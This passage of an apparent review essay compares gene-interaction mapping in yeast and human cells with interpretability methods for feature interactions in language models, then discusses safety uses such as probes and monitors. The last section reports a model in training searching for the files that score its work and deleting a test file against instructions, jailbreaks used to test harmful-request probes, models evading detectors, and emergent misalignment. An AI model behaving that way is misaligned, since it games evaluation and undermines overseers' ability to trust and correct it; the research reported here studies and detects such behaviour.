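Kuzmin and colleagues looked only for negative interactions and found them in 1.6% of the triples, compared with 2.3% of the pairs in the same experiments. The three-way interactions were about 25% weaker on average. But there are so many triples that they estimate around 100 million three-way interactions, at least a hundred times the number of pairwise ones. They call an exhaustive search "intractable with our current methodology".

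About two-thirds of the three-way interactions made an existing pairwise interaction worse. Pairs of genes with similar profiles also tended to have more three-way interactions (a correlation of 0.41). A map of pairwise interactions can therefore help researchers choose which triples to test, although they could not have used it to predict the other third of the three-way interactions directly.

The results also show that single deletions can understate how many genes a cell needs. Yeast can survive the loss of most genes individually, but Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that a cell would need more than 70% of its genes once pairwise interactions are taken into account, and perhaps nearly all of them once three-way interactions are included.

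Human cells have more genes than yeast and are harder to work with. Billmann, Costanzo and colleagues (2026) used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable about 4 million pairs of genes in a human cell line, and found about 89,000 interactions (*Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles*). They paired each of 222 chosen genes with about 17,300 others, which covered less than 3% of the possible pairs. The genes formed the same kind of hierarchy as in yeast, from complexes and pathways up to compartments.

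In a few cases, researchers have worked out why two human genes interact. *Mapping the genetic landscape of human cells*, which covers 222,784 pairs in two cancer cell lines, traces one interaction to a chemical that cells make as a step in producing cholesterol. When this chemical builds up, the cell runs short of the building blocks of DNA and damages its DNA while copying it. The cell then needs a particular repair pathway to survive.

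None of these maps measures the interactions that might matter in a GWAS. Disabling a gene is a much larger change than most natural variants cause, and cells in a dish don't have traits such as height or schizophrenia risk.

### What an experimenter can do to a network

Agricultural researchers faced the problem of interactions long before gene editing. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, a survey by Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), traces factorial experiments, which test treatments in every combination, back to an English research station in 1843. Many researchers nevertheless preferred to study one treatment at a time. In 1926 Ronald Fisher, who had given epistasis its statistical meaning, stressed that only factorial experiments could provide information about interactions.

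Nobody can run such an experiment on human genomes, and linkage makes some combinations of variants very rare. Yeast geneticists can choose the combinations, but their measurements are noisy. Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that they missed about 40% of the three-way interactions among the triples they tested.

Interpretability researchers can remove any set of components, hold everything else fixed and record every activation. If the result is surprising, they can run the same prompt again with one more change. They can also edit just one of two features that are always active together, so linkage is not an obstacle.

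Researchers can also use a network's weights to narrow the search. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) proves that inputs to a simple feedforward network can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit. For each unit, the method sorts the inputs by weight and considers only the top two, the top three and so on as possible interactions. A network with 100 inputs and 140 hidden units in its first layer has 13,860 such candidates, compared with about 10³⁰ possible subsets of the inputs.

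The method works best when training has pushed most of the weights towards zero. If every input has a sizeable weight at every unit, requiring interacting inputs to share a unit rules out almost no candidates. Transformers also mix information through attention, which the proof does not cover.

Yeast geneticists can add to one map of genes for years, whereas researchers might have to redo a map of feature interactions whenever someone retrains the dictionary.

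Costanzo and colleagues could also rely on the cell being modular, and could check their clusters against decades of independent work on which proteins bind to each other and where in the cell they act. Interpretability researchers could also cluster features by their interaction profiles. Some such structure probably exists, since the heads that help GPT-2 small copy text form a recognisable community. But training may not divide a network into neat modules, and researchers have no independent catalogue to check the clusters against.

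### One formula for every subset

Geneticists and interpretability researchers can describe the effects of many parts with the same formula. Set xᵢ to +1 if part i is present and −1 if it is absent. Then

outcome = β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ + Σᵢⱼ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σᵢⱼₖ βᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

This is the Walsh expansion, a kind of Fourier transform. With n parts, it has 2ⁿ coefficients, one for each subset, so it can reproduce any pattern of outcomes exactly. Each coefficient is the average, over all subsets, of the outcome multiplied by the corresponding x's.

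In Dupic and colleagues' example, the outcome is 1 only when both parts are present, so every coefficient is ¼ and E_AB is 1. A pair's coefficient is always a quarter of the average of E_AB over every combination of the other parts. When each part is present half the time, the variance of the outcome is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding β₀. Apart from fitting errors, Ma and colleagues' SAR₁ is the share of this variance that comes from pairs and larger groups.

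Rijal, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring genotype-phenotype maps using attention models*, start from this formula in their study of 100,000 offspring of two yeast strains. The parents differ at about 41,594 loci, which form 865 million pairs. Even pairwise coefficients are often difficult to estimate from such data, and Rijal and colleagues write that higher-order ones are "in practice almost always impossible to estimate".

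They trained a neural network with attention layers to predict growth instead. For 1,000 loci, a model with single and pairwise effects has 500,501 parameters, while their network has 25,297. It made better predictions for new offspring than the standard methods when epistasis was substantial. However, the network doesn't provide a list of the interactions it has learned, so a geneticist who wants to understand the mechanism has to interpret the network.

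### SPEX

The Walsh expansion is manageable if it is sparse, meaning that almost all its coefficients are close to zero. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this sparsity to find interactions among up to about 1,000 pieces of a language model's input, such as words or sentences. The same mathematics also applies to dictionary features and any other parts that researchers can remove.

SPEX hides many different subsets of the input and records how the output changes. It chooses the subsets so that the coefficients fall into 256 groups, and the measurements give the total for each group. If a group contains only one large coefficient, the total roughly equals that coefficient.

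To identify which pieces that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the measurements after reversing the state of certain pieces, so that hidden ones are shown and shown ones are hidden. Each reversal flips the sign of the total if it affects an odd number of the pieces in the interaction. The pattern of signs identifies the pieces, and SPEX uses an error-correcting code from telecommunications to read the pattern despite some noise. It does this with three different groupings and uses the coefficients it finds in one to help separate the coefficients in the others.

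The number of runs for n pieces is approximately

3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂ n

This gives about 26,000 runs for 100 pieces and 38,000 for 1,000. A thousand pieces form about 8 × 10¹² groups of five, so SPEX tests only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

On long inputs, SPEX was up to about 20% better at predicting the effects of hiding random pieces of the input than methods that score each piece separately. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary to answer the question.

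Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. There is no reason to pull the lever, but the model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the usual puzzle. That is plausible, although the interaction shows only which words led the model to the wrong answer, not how it processed them.

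### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs take a lot of compute for a large model. Butler and colleagues noticed that strong interactions are usually hierarchical, meaning that if three words interact strongly, some of the pairs and single words among them tend to have strong effects too. When they dropped one piece from each of the strongest interactions, what remained was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time on average. Single pieces pass this test almost automatically, but a stricter test that required every smaller subset to be strong also supported the pattern. The pattern resembles Kuzmin and colleagues' finding that most three-way interactions in yeast build on pairwise ones.

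ProxySPEX hides random subsets of the input and fits a collection of decision trees to the model's resulting outputs. Each tree splits on one piece of the input at a time, for example on whether "never" is present and, if so, whether "fails" is present, so it builds larger interactions out of smaller ones. ProxySPEX then converts the trees exactly into Walsh coefficients, and about 200 of these are enough to keep nearly all the accuracy.

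ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. It was also 15% to 25% more accurate on average than an additive model, which stopped improving as the number of runs grew.

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to components inside a model. They switched off 5,000 random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1 8B and measured accuracy on American history questions, which took about 2.5 hours. They did this for early, middle and late layers, and used the results to decide which heads to remove. On new questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with an additive model or with the best of 5,000 random choices.

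Interactions made up more of the effect in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Liu, Li and Wu had instead found larger interactions between layers than within them, for neurons involved in refusal. The two experiments are hard to compare, partly because one measured accuracy and the other logits. Butler and colleagues also scaled up the remaining heads in a layer to compensate for the missing ones. This makes each head's contribution depend on how many others in its layer are present, which can itself create an interaction. But it would not obviously explain why interactions made up more of the effect in later layers.

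### When interactions are dense

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity. If thousands of coefficients are large, each of the 256 groups contains several, and a group's total no longer reveals any one of them. Using more groups helps, but doubling the number of groups doubles the number of runs. Without some further pattern to exploit, finding a given number of unrelated coefficients takes at least that many runs. If every pair among 1,000 parts mattered, researchers would need about half a million runs.

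ProxySPEX uses between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs. A million parts would need 40 to 160 million runs, which would take two to nine years on one processor at 1.7 seconds each. This rule assumes that the number of important coefficients grows only in proportion to the number of parts. If 4% of feature pairs interacted, as in the yeast map, a million features would have 20 billion interactions. Measuring that many coefficients would take at least a thousand years at the same speed, and the list would be useless unless someone could group its entries as Costanzo and colleagues did. Feature interactions may be much sparser than this, but SPEX's success on words and sentences does not show that they are.

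Sampling random subsets makes some hidden interactions easier to find. A component with one backup looks useless when researchers remove it alone, but the backup is missing from half of the random subsets, so the component's effect appears in the average. In the Walsh expansion, the component and its backup each have a coefficient as large as their interaction's.

Larger backup groups are harder to detect. Suppose any one of ten components is enough for a behaviour. A random half of the components leaves out all ten only about once in 1,024 runs, so 5,000 runs would include about five failures. With 20 interchangeable components, 5,000 runs would probably include none. The coefficients don't help either, because the interaction is spread evenly over every non-empty subset of the group. For ten components, each of the 1,023 subsets has a coefficient of about 0.001.

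ProxySPEX has trouble finding interactions among a group of parts when no smaller group of those parts has an effect. For example, an outcome might be high when two parts are both present or both absent, and low otherwise. Each part's average effect is zero, so testing either one first does not improve a tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do badly when a function consists only of five-way interactions.

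Researchers who already know one of the interacting parts can search for the others with fewer runs. Conditional co-ablation removes the known components and then tests each remaining one, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of components. Kuzmin and colleagues similarly started from chosen pairs of genes. Both approaches depend on choosing a good starting point, as Gong and colleagues found when they removed heads other than the name movers.

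## From circuits for single prompts to explanations of behaviour

Researchers can avoid most of this search by building an attribution graph, which covers only the features active on one prompt. This is much easier than listing every interaction in the network, but an explanation of a behaviour has to cover many prompts.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's method. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. It has five steps:

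1. Replace the MLPs. A cross-layer transcoder stands in for the model's MLP neurons. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.
2. Freeze the attention. The researchers record how strongly each attention head attended to each word on this prompt and hold those values fixed. They also fix the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream.
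3. Add error terms. The transcoder never reproduces the MLP outputs exactly, so the researchers add the missing part back as a constant. The substitute model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Trace the effects. The edge from a source s to a target feature t is the source's strength times a weight that sums over all the frozen paths between them:

   A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

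The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Pruning then keeps only the most influential nodes, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The main path ran from Dallas features to Texas features to features that promote the word "Austin", and a shortcut ran directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the main path, they suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated California features, after which Haiku answered "Sacramento".

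### Interactions inside a frozen graph

The edges into a feature add up exactly, but the effects of removing their sources may not, because each feature has a threshold. If a feature passes its threshold only when two sources are both active, removing either one switches it off, and removing both has no further effect. The sources therefore interact, even though the graph looks additive.

Haiku's addition circuit contains real thresholds of this kind. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, features for a final 6 and a final 9 feed a feature for the combination "6 + 9", which promotes answers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs features for particular combinations. A feature that applies a threshold to a sum of separate inputs cannot respond to all the pairs of numbers that add up to 5 and no others. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 +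 4. The interaction between 6 and 9 therefore appears in the graph as a node, which researchers can inspect and suppress.

Interactions that run through attention get no such node. Suppose a head copies a feature of strength 1 to a later word, multiplied by an attention weight. If the weight is 0.9 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, the edge is 0.9 in the first graph and 0.1 in the second. Another feature in the prompt may have caused the difference, but neither graph has an edge for that effect, because the researchers fixed the attention weight before tracing. Each graph is correct for its own prompt, but someone who used the first graph to predict the edge on the second prompt would overestimate it by a factor of nine.

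Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this made the graph "essentially useless". One prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku supplies "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally" without showing why the model attended to that word rather than another. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

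The experiments that checked the graphs also kept attention fixed, so they could not reveal these missing interactions. Fixing attention also makes it almost certain that suppressing one feature will have the predicted effect on the features it feeds directly, because the prediction and the result come from the same fixed weights. The informative test is whether the effect continues as predicted through several steps to the output.

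The graph also omits features that are inactive because something suppressed them. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and are switched off by features for familiar names. This is masking, as in the Labrador's coat. An ordinary graph for a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan omits the suppressed features, although Haiku answers partly because they are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, much as a breeder discovers the E locus only by seeing dogs that differ at it.

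### How often the graphs were informative

The error terms guarantee that each graph reproduces the model's output on its own prompt, so this agreement is no evidence that the transcoder is accurate. A fairer test leaves out the error terms and lets attention run normally. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test with their largest transcoder for the research model, on prompts where the original model predicted the next word correctly with a probability below 80%. The most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of them.

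They also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence the graphs implied. When they perturbed the original model and the substitute in the same way, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. An edge between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of edges.

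Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases existence proofs and a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one failure, a user disguised a request for malware by scrambling its spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

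A quarter is a respectable success rate for a new method, but the figure is subjective and comes from the people who built the tool. They also chose the prompts, so it does not measure what share of a model's behaviour the graphs could explain.

Redundancy was common in the successful cases, with several pathways working in parallel on almost every prompt. For instance, features specific to Michael Jordan and a general pathway for naming a sport both supported the word "basketball". Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so researchers had to push them to negative multiples of their original strength. Edits that large may produce interactions that are weak or absent when the model runs normally.

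### Attention as products of feature pairs

Four months later, some of the same researchers put part of the missing interaction back. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from how an attention head chooses where to look. The head compares the current word (the query) with each earlier word (the key) and computes a score. Each score is a product of the two words' activations, so if both sets of activations are sums of features, the score expands into pairs:

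score = Σᵢⱼ qᵢ kⱼ mᵢⱼ + terms for biases and errors

Here qᵢ is the strength of a feature at the query, kⱼ is the strength of a feature at the key, and mᵢⱼ measures how well the head matches the two. Each term is a pairwise interaction, since it is zero if either feature is absent. The number mᵢⱼ comes from the model's weights and the feature dictionary. Apart from adjustments for normalisation and word position, it is the same on every prompt, which makes it more general than an edge in a frozen graph.

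For Aunt Sally, the important heads attended both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from those heads' input at the word "Sally", Haiku began to predict generic aunts' names. For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to "correct answer" features, which were active on the option 1945. The researchers had suspected this mechanism earlier but could not confirm it from the original graphs.

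When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku seems to use attention heads that detect whether the object and colour match, rather than recalling the colour of bananas and comparing it with the colour in the question. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raises the scores of heads that respond to matches and lowers the scores of heads that respond to clashes, while "banana" and "red" does the reverse. Neither word alone could provide this signal, because the answer depends on the combination. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the inputs to these heads changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

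This is strong evidence that an interaction need not prevent an explanation. The interaction was tractable here because the researchers knew its mathematical form in advance and only had to examine the features active on two words. If 200 features are active on each word, one head has 40,000 products, which a computer can easily rank by size.

A head's effect depends on more than the score. Earlier words compete for the head's attention, so a high score at one word matters less if another word scores higher. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important competitors. The head also multiplies its attention weight by a third feature, at the word it attends to, to produce the information it moves, so the full effect involves at least three features.

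Backup components also complicate the tests. The researchers had to edit roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to change the Aunt Sally answer. When they stopped the other heads from adjusting their attention, they needed fewer than half as many edits. They suspect that later heads compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

### Transcoders that learn a different mechanism

Because a transcoder replaces a step of the network's computation, it can produce the right outputs in the wrong way, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, gives a very simple example. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, and treats every number separately:

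yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learns to do this. Olah then made one list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder added a feature that recognises this list and outputs the answer directly.

The transcoder still produces the right outputs, but it misrepresents how the original network computes them. In the network, the first output depends only on the first number. In the transcoder, near the repeated list, it depends on the first three numbers together, an interaction that the network does not have. Sparsity training encouraged this because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three. In the toy model, Olah removed the extra feature by also training the transcoder to match how the network's outputs change when its inputs change slightly.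 For real models, Olah expects that a perfect match would be undesirable because superposition blurs those changes.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a transcoder skips a step that the network performs. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1. Its output is 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table of eight features that went straight from the inputs to the answer.

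Measuring interactions among the inputs could not have exposed the mistake. The output equals

¼(1 − ab − cd + abcd)

so it has two pairwise interactions, one four-way interaction and no single effects. Those coefficients are the same whether the network works in two steps or looks the answer up. To tell the difference, the researchers had to intervene between the layers, where cutting the connection broke the original network.

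Training penalises a cross-layer transcoder only lightly for skipping steps, because the penalty grows slowly with the number of layers a feature writes to. Writing equally to four layers makes the penalised quantity about twice as large as writing to one, whereas four separate features would each add their own penalty. In GPT-2 small, the team's cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while transcoders limited to one layer each had roughly the same number in every layer.

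The two kinds of transcoder can lead to different explanations of the same behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, the team studied how the model completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". With single-layer transcoders, the prediction appeared to come largely from general features for lists of present-tense verbs, with some memorisation. With the cross-layer transcoder, it appeared to come from memorisation alone. Suppressing the verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, which favours the first explanation. The team acknowledges that the second could still be right, because nobody knows the true circuit. A commenter also pointed out that, for the toy result, the team had not checked whether the lookup table gives different answers on inputs other than +1 and −1, where a wrong mechanism would cause wrong predictions.

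Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a version of this trade-off. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a graph from single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the graph from cross-layer transcoders placed them all in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model strengthens the signal step by step, the graph omits that process.

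### Circuits made of neurons

One way to avoid invented mechanisms is to return to the network's own neurons, which most researchers had abandoned in favour of dictionary features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) argues that earlier comparisons of neurons with these features were unfair because they used the output of an MLP, where each number mixes contributions from many neurons. Using the neurons' activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

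They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each circuit on faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is set to its average, and completeness is whether the behaviour disappears when the circuit itself is set to its average. About 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both. Completeness matters for epistasis because a circuit with an effective backup elsewhere in the model would fail that test.

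The team also reproduced the Dallas example in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for chat. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

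Unlike dictionary features, neurons are the same for every laboratory that studies the model, and they leave no reconstruction error. But a circuit with few neurons can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 preselected neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to preserve more than 80% of the behaviour. They say a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their tracing method also freezes attention, so it has the same limitation as the transcoder graphs, although they ran the final tests on the original model.

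### Networks trained to have small circuits

The most readable circuits come from networks that researchers designed to have them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to interact through.

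They tested 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that still performed well when they fixed every other part at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, another detects which kind, and an attention head uses the first to find the mark and the second to copy its type.

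A circuit for closing nested lists passed a harder test, in which researchers used it to predict mistakes they had not yet seen. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and stray brackets in an earlier comment should make it close too many. The researchers observed both mistakes. Very long lists also caused ordinary models of similar ability to close too few brackets, so those models may use a related mechanism.

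Gao and colleagues closely examined three circuits that they chose because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The quotation-mark components have 41 connections in total, but the main components for nested lists have 283, and parts the researchers left out of their description add 1,217 more. They also found some concepts spread over several parts that also do other jobs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

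These results show that a network can perform a task with few interactions, but they are much weaker evidence about how existing models perform it. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the frontier. As a possible workaround, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon.

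### Putting the local circuits together

Ameisen and colleagues say they are aiming for a circuit whose parts and connections mean the same thing on every input, and that their graphs fall short of this. The simplest approach would be to merge many graphs, but that requires the same features to appear in each, and often they do not. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, because the dictionary had split "about to say 'during'" into many narrower features. Larger dictionaries tended to split concepts more finely.

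Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives an example of a graph that explains one prompt reasonably well but explains the general task poorly. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and traced one prompt from the year task, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had identified neurons that suppress years before the starting year, whatever that year is. The highest-ranked transcoder feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers, which is correct for 1711. But it also promoted 62 when the war started in 1790, even though 1762 is before 1790. Another feature had an effect only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714.

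Some of the merging can be automated. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* groups features by how they respond to deliberately varied prompts. This worked fairly well for two circuits about capital cities. Tests that swapped one place for another suggested that early-layer and late-layer features differ in what carries over to new prompts.

Researchers can also skip the individual prompts and read the connections between features directly from the transcoder's weights. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and ran into interference. All the features share the residual stream, so nearly all of them are connected, much as nearly all active genes are in the omnigenic model, but many of these connections never matter. In a sample of about 150 million tokens (words or word fragments), even some of the strongest positive connections joined features that were never active together.

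To filter out the useless connections, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V(s→t) · E[a(s)·a(t)] / E[a(t)]

V is the original weight and E is an average over a large body of text. Many more of the top connections made sense after this adjustment. But the adjusted weight depends on the texts used for the average as well as on the network, just as Fisher's average effects depend on the population. A connection that matters only in rare situations will therefore look unimportant. The adjustment also tends to discard suppression. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together and their adjusted weight is zero. Masking is therefore missing from the general circuit, as it is from the graph for a single prompt.

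The method worked best in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable and formed a general version of the circuit for 36 + 59, with some features tracking the final digit and others the approximate size of the answer. Even here, the researchers had mislabelled some features when they relied on example texts, and they corrected the labels only because they could check every possible sum.

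Longer texts are much harder to analyse. In the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson note that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. They trained an SAE on activations averaged over each conversation turn, which gives far fewer features to read. A language model preferred these features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. However, they were worse for identifying the right turn among ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary features. Averaging also discards the order of the steps that a circuit is supposed to explain.

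Whether local circuits can be combined depends largely on how many properties of the prompt affect each edge. Suppose an edge's strength depends on ten yes-or-no properties. If the properties can interact in any way, there are 1,024 cases, and a graph for one prompt describes one of them. If only single properties and pairs matter, 56 numbers describe every case. Arithmetic, quotation marks and nested lists have few relevant properties, which researchers could list in advance. Nobody has such a list for a behaviour such as refusing a harmful request. None of these studies measured how quickly an edge changes from one prompt to the next.

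## What interactions mean for safety uses of interpretability

An explanation that holds on only some prompts may still be good enough for a safety team, depending on how the team uses it. The team may want to detect a known concept (such as an intention to deceive) while a model is running, to change a behaviour by editing the model's activations, or to be assured that the model will not misbehave in untested conditions.

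Interactions matter least for detection, because a detector doesn't change the model. It only has to track the concept, however many parts combined to produce it. For example, a request might be harmful only because it both names a poison and asks how to hide it, but earlier layers may already have combined those two facts into one direction that a detector can read. Similarly, the height score predicts height without explaining what the variants do.

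The effect of an edit to a model can depend on what else is active at the time. Someone who edits a model can still measure the effect on the prompts they care about, and that measurement includes any interactions. But extrapolating to a stronger edit or a different kind of prompt is risky, because the interactions may change.

Safety assurance always involves extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones. Suppose a model misbehaves only when three conditions coincide, and each condition holds independently in 1% of conversations. The model will misbehave in one conversation in a million. In 10,000 test conversations, each condition will hold about 100 times and each pair about once, but there is only a 1% chance that all three will ever coincide. If the conditions had additive effects, each would make misbehaviour slightly more likely by itself, and the 100 or so conversations containing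 it might show this. With a pure three-way interaction, conversations with only one or two of the conditions show no effect. Yet 100 million real conversations would include about 100 failures, and an attacker who discovered the combination could produce a failure every time.

### Probes against dictionary features

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples, so they have to know in advance what they are looking for. An SAE probe works the same way but uses only a few dictionary features. Some researchers hoped this restriction would make SAE probes more reliable on unfamiliar prompts, since they would have fewer ways to pick up coincidental patterns in the training data.

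In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this hope. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, then tried them on requests from other datasets. Some of these requests included jailbreaks (text meant to bypass a model's safety training) that the probes had not seen. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

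The ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training data, but about 20 together could. Those features also worked on new prompts of the same kind as the training data, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Interactions between features probably don't explain this result. Linear probes also did significantly worse when Smith and colleagues trained them on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations, so the reconstruction was apparently missing some of the relevant information.

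Sam Marks objected that the experiment does not test whether SAEs decompose activations well, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce a better sparse probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggests that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection is reasonable as a point about dictionaries, but a team that wants to catch harmful requests should clearly use the linear probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) likewise found that SAE features occasionally beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a combination of simpler methods did not consistently help.

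SAE features have an advantage when researchers lack labelled examples or don't know what is wrong. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected this before comparing the probes, though they think they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

Anthropic uses SAE features to monitor training, and its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes the procedure. Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception and cheating, and flagged training transcripts on which a feature was unusually active. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. In one of them, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model being trained searched its file system for the files used to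 score its work.

The card also shows how both kinds of detector can fail. Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, and found it somewhat noisy. In another case, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify such files. A second model, which Anthropic had trained to describe activations in words, produced descriptions about grading on roughly 10% of the text. These descriptions can include invented details, but they recurred often enough for Anthropic to believe them. The SAE had no active feature for awareness of a grader, perhaps because it was too small to learn one, so the lack of a detection is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

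Detection also becomes harder if developers train a model to avoid setting off the detector. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, the model may then represent the same concept in another direction. Anthropic used its detectors to find and sometimes fix problems in training, but never as a direct training signal.

### The toxic persona

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for its cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

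They used an SAE with 2.1 million features and compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning. They then steered GPT-4o with the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed malicious answers in the fine-tuned models.

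The change in the feature's activity also worked well for detection, separating every misaligned model from every aligned one the team examined. The activity had already risen substantially when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the behavioural test still showed 0% misalignment. The test first showed misalignment when 25% of the data was bad for health advice and 75% for code.

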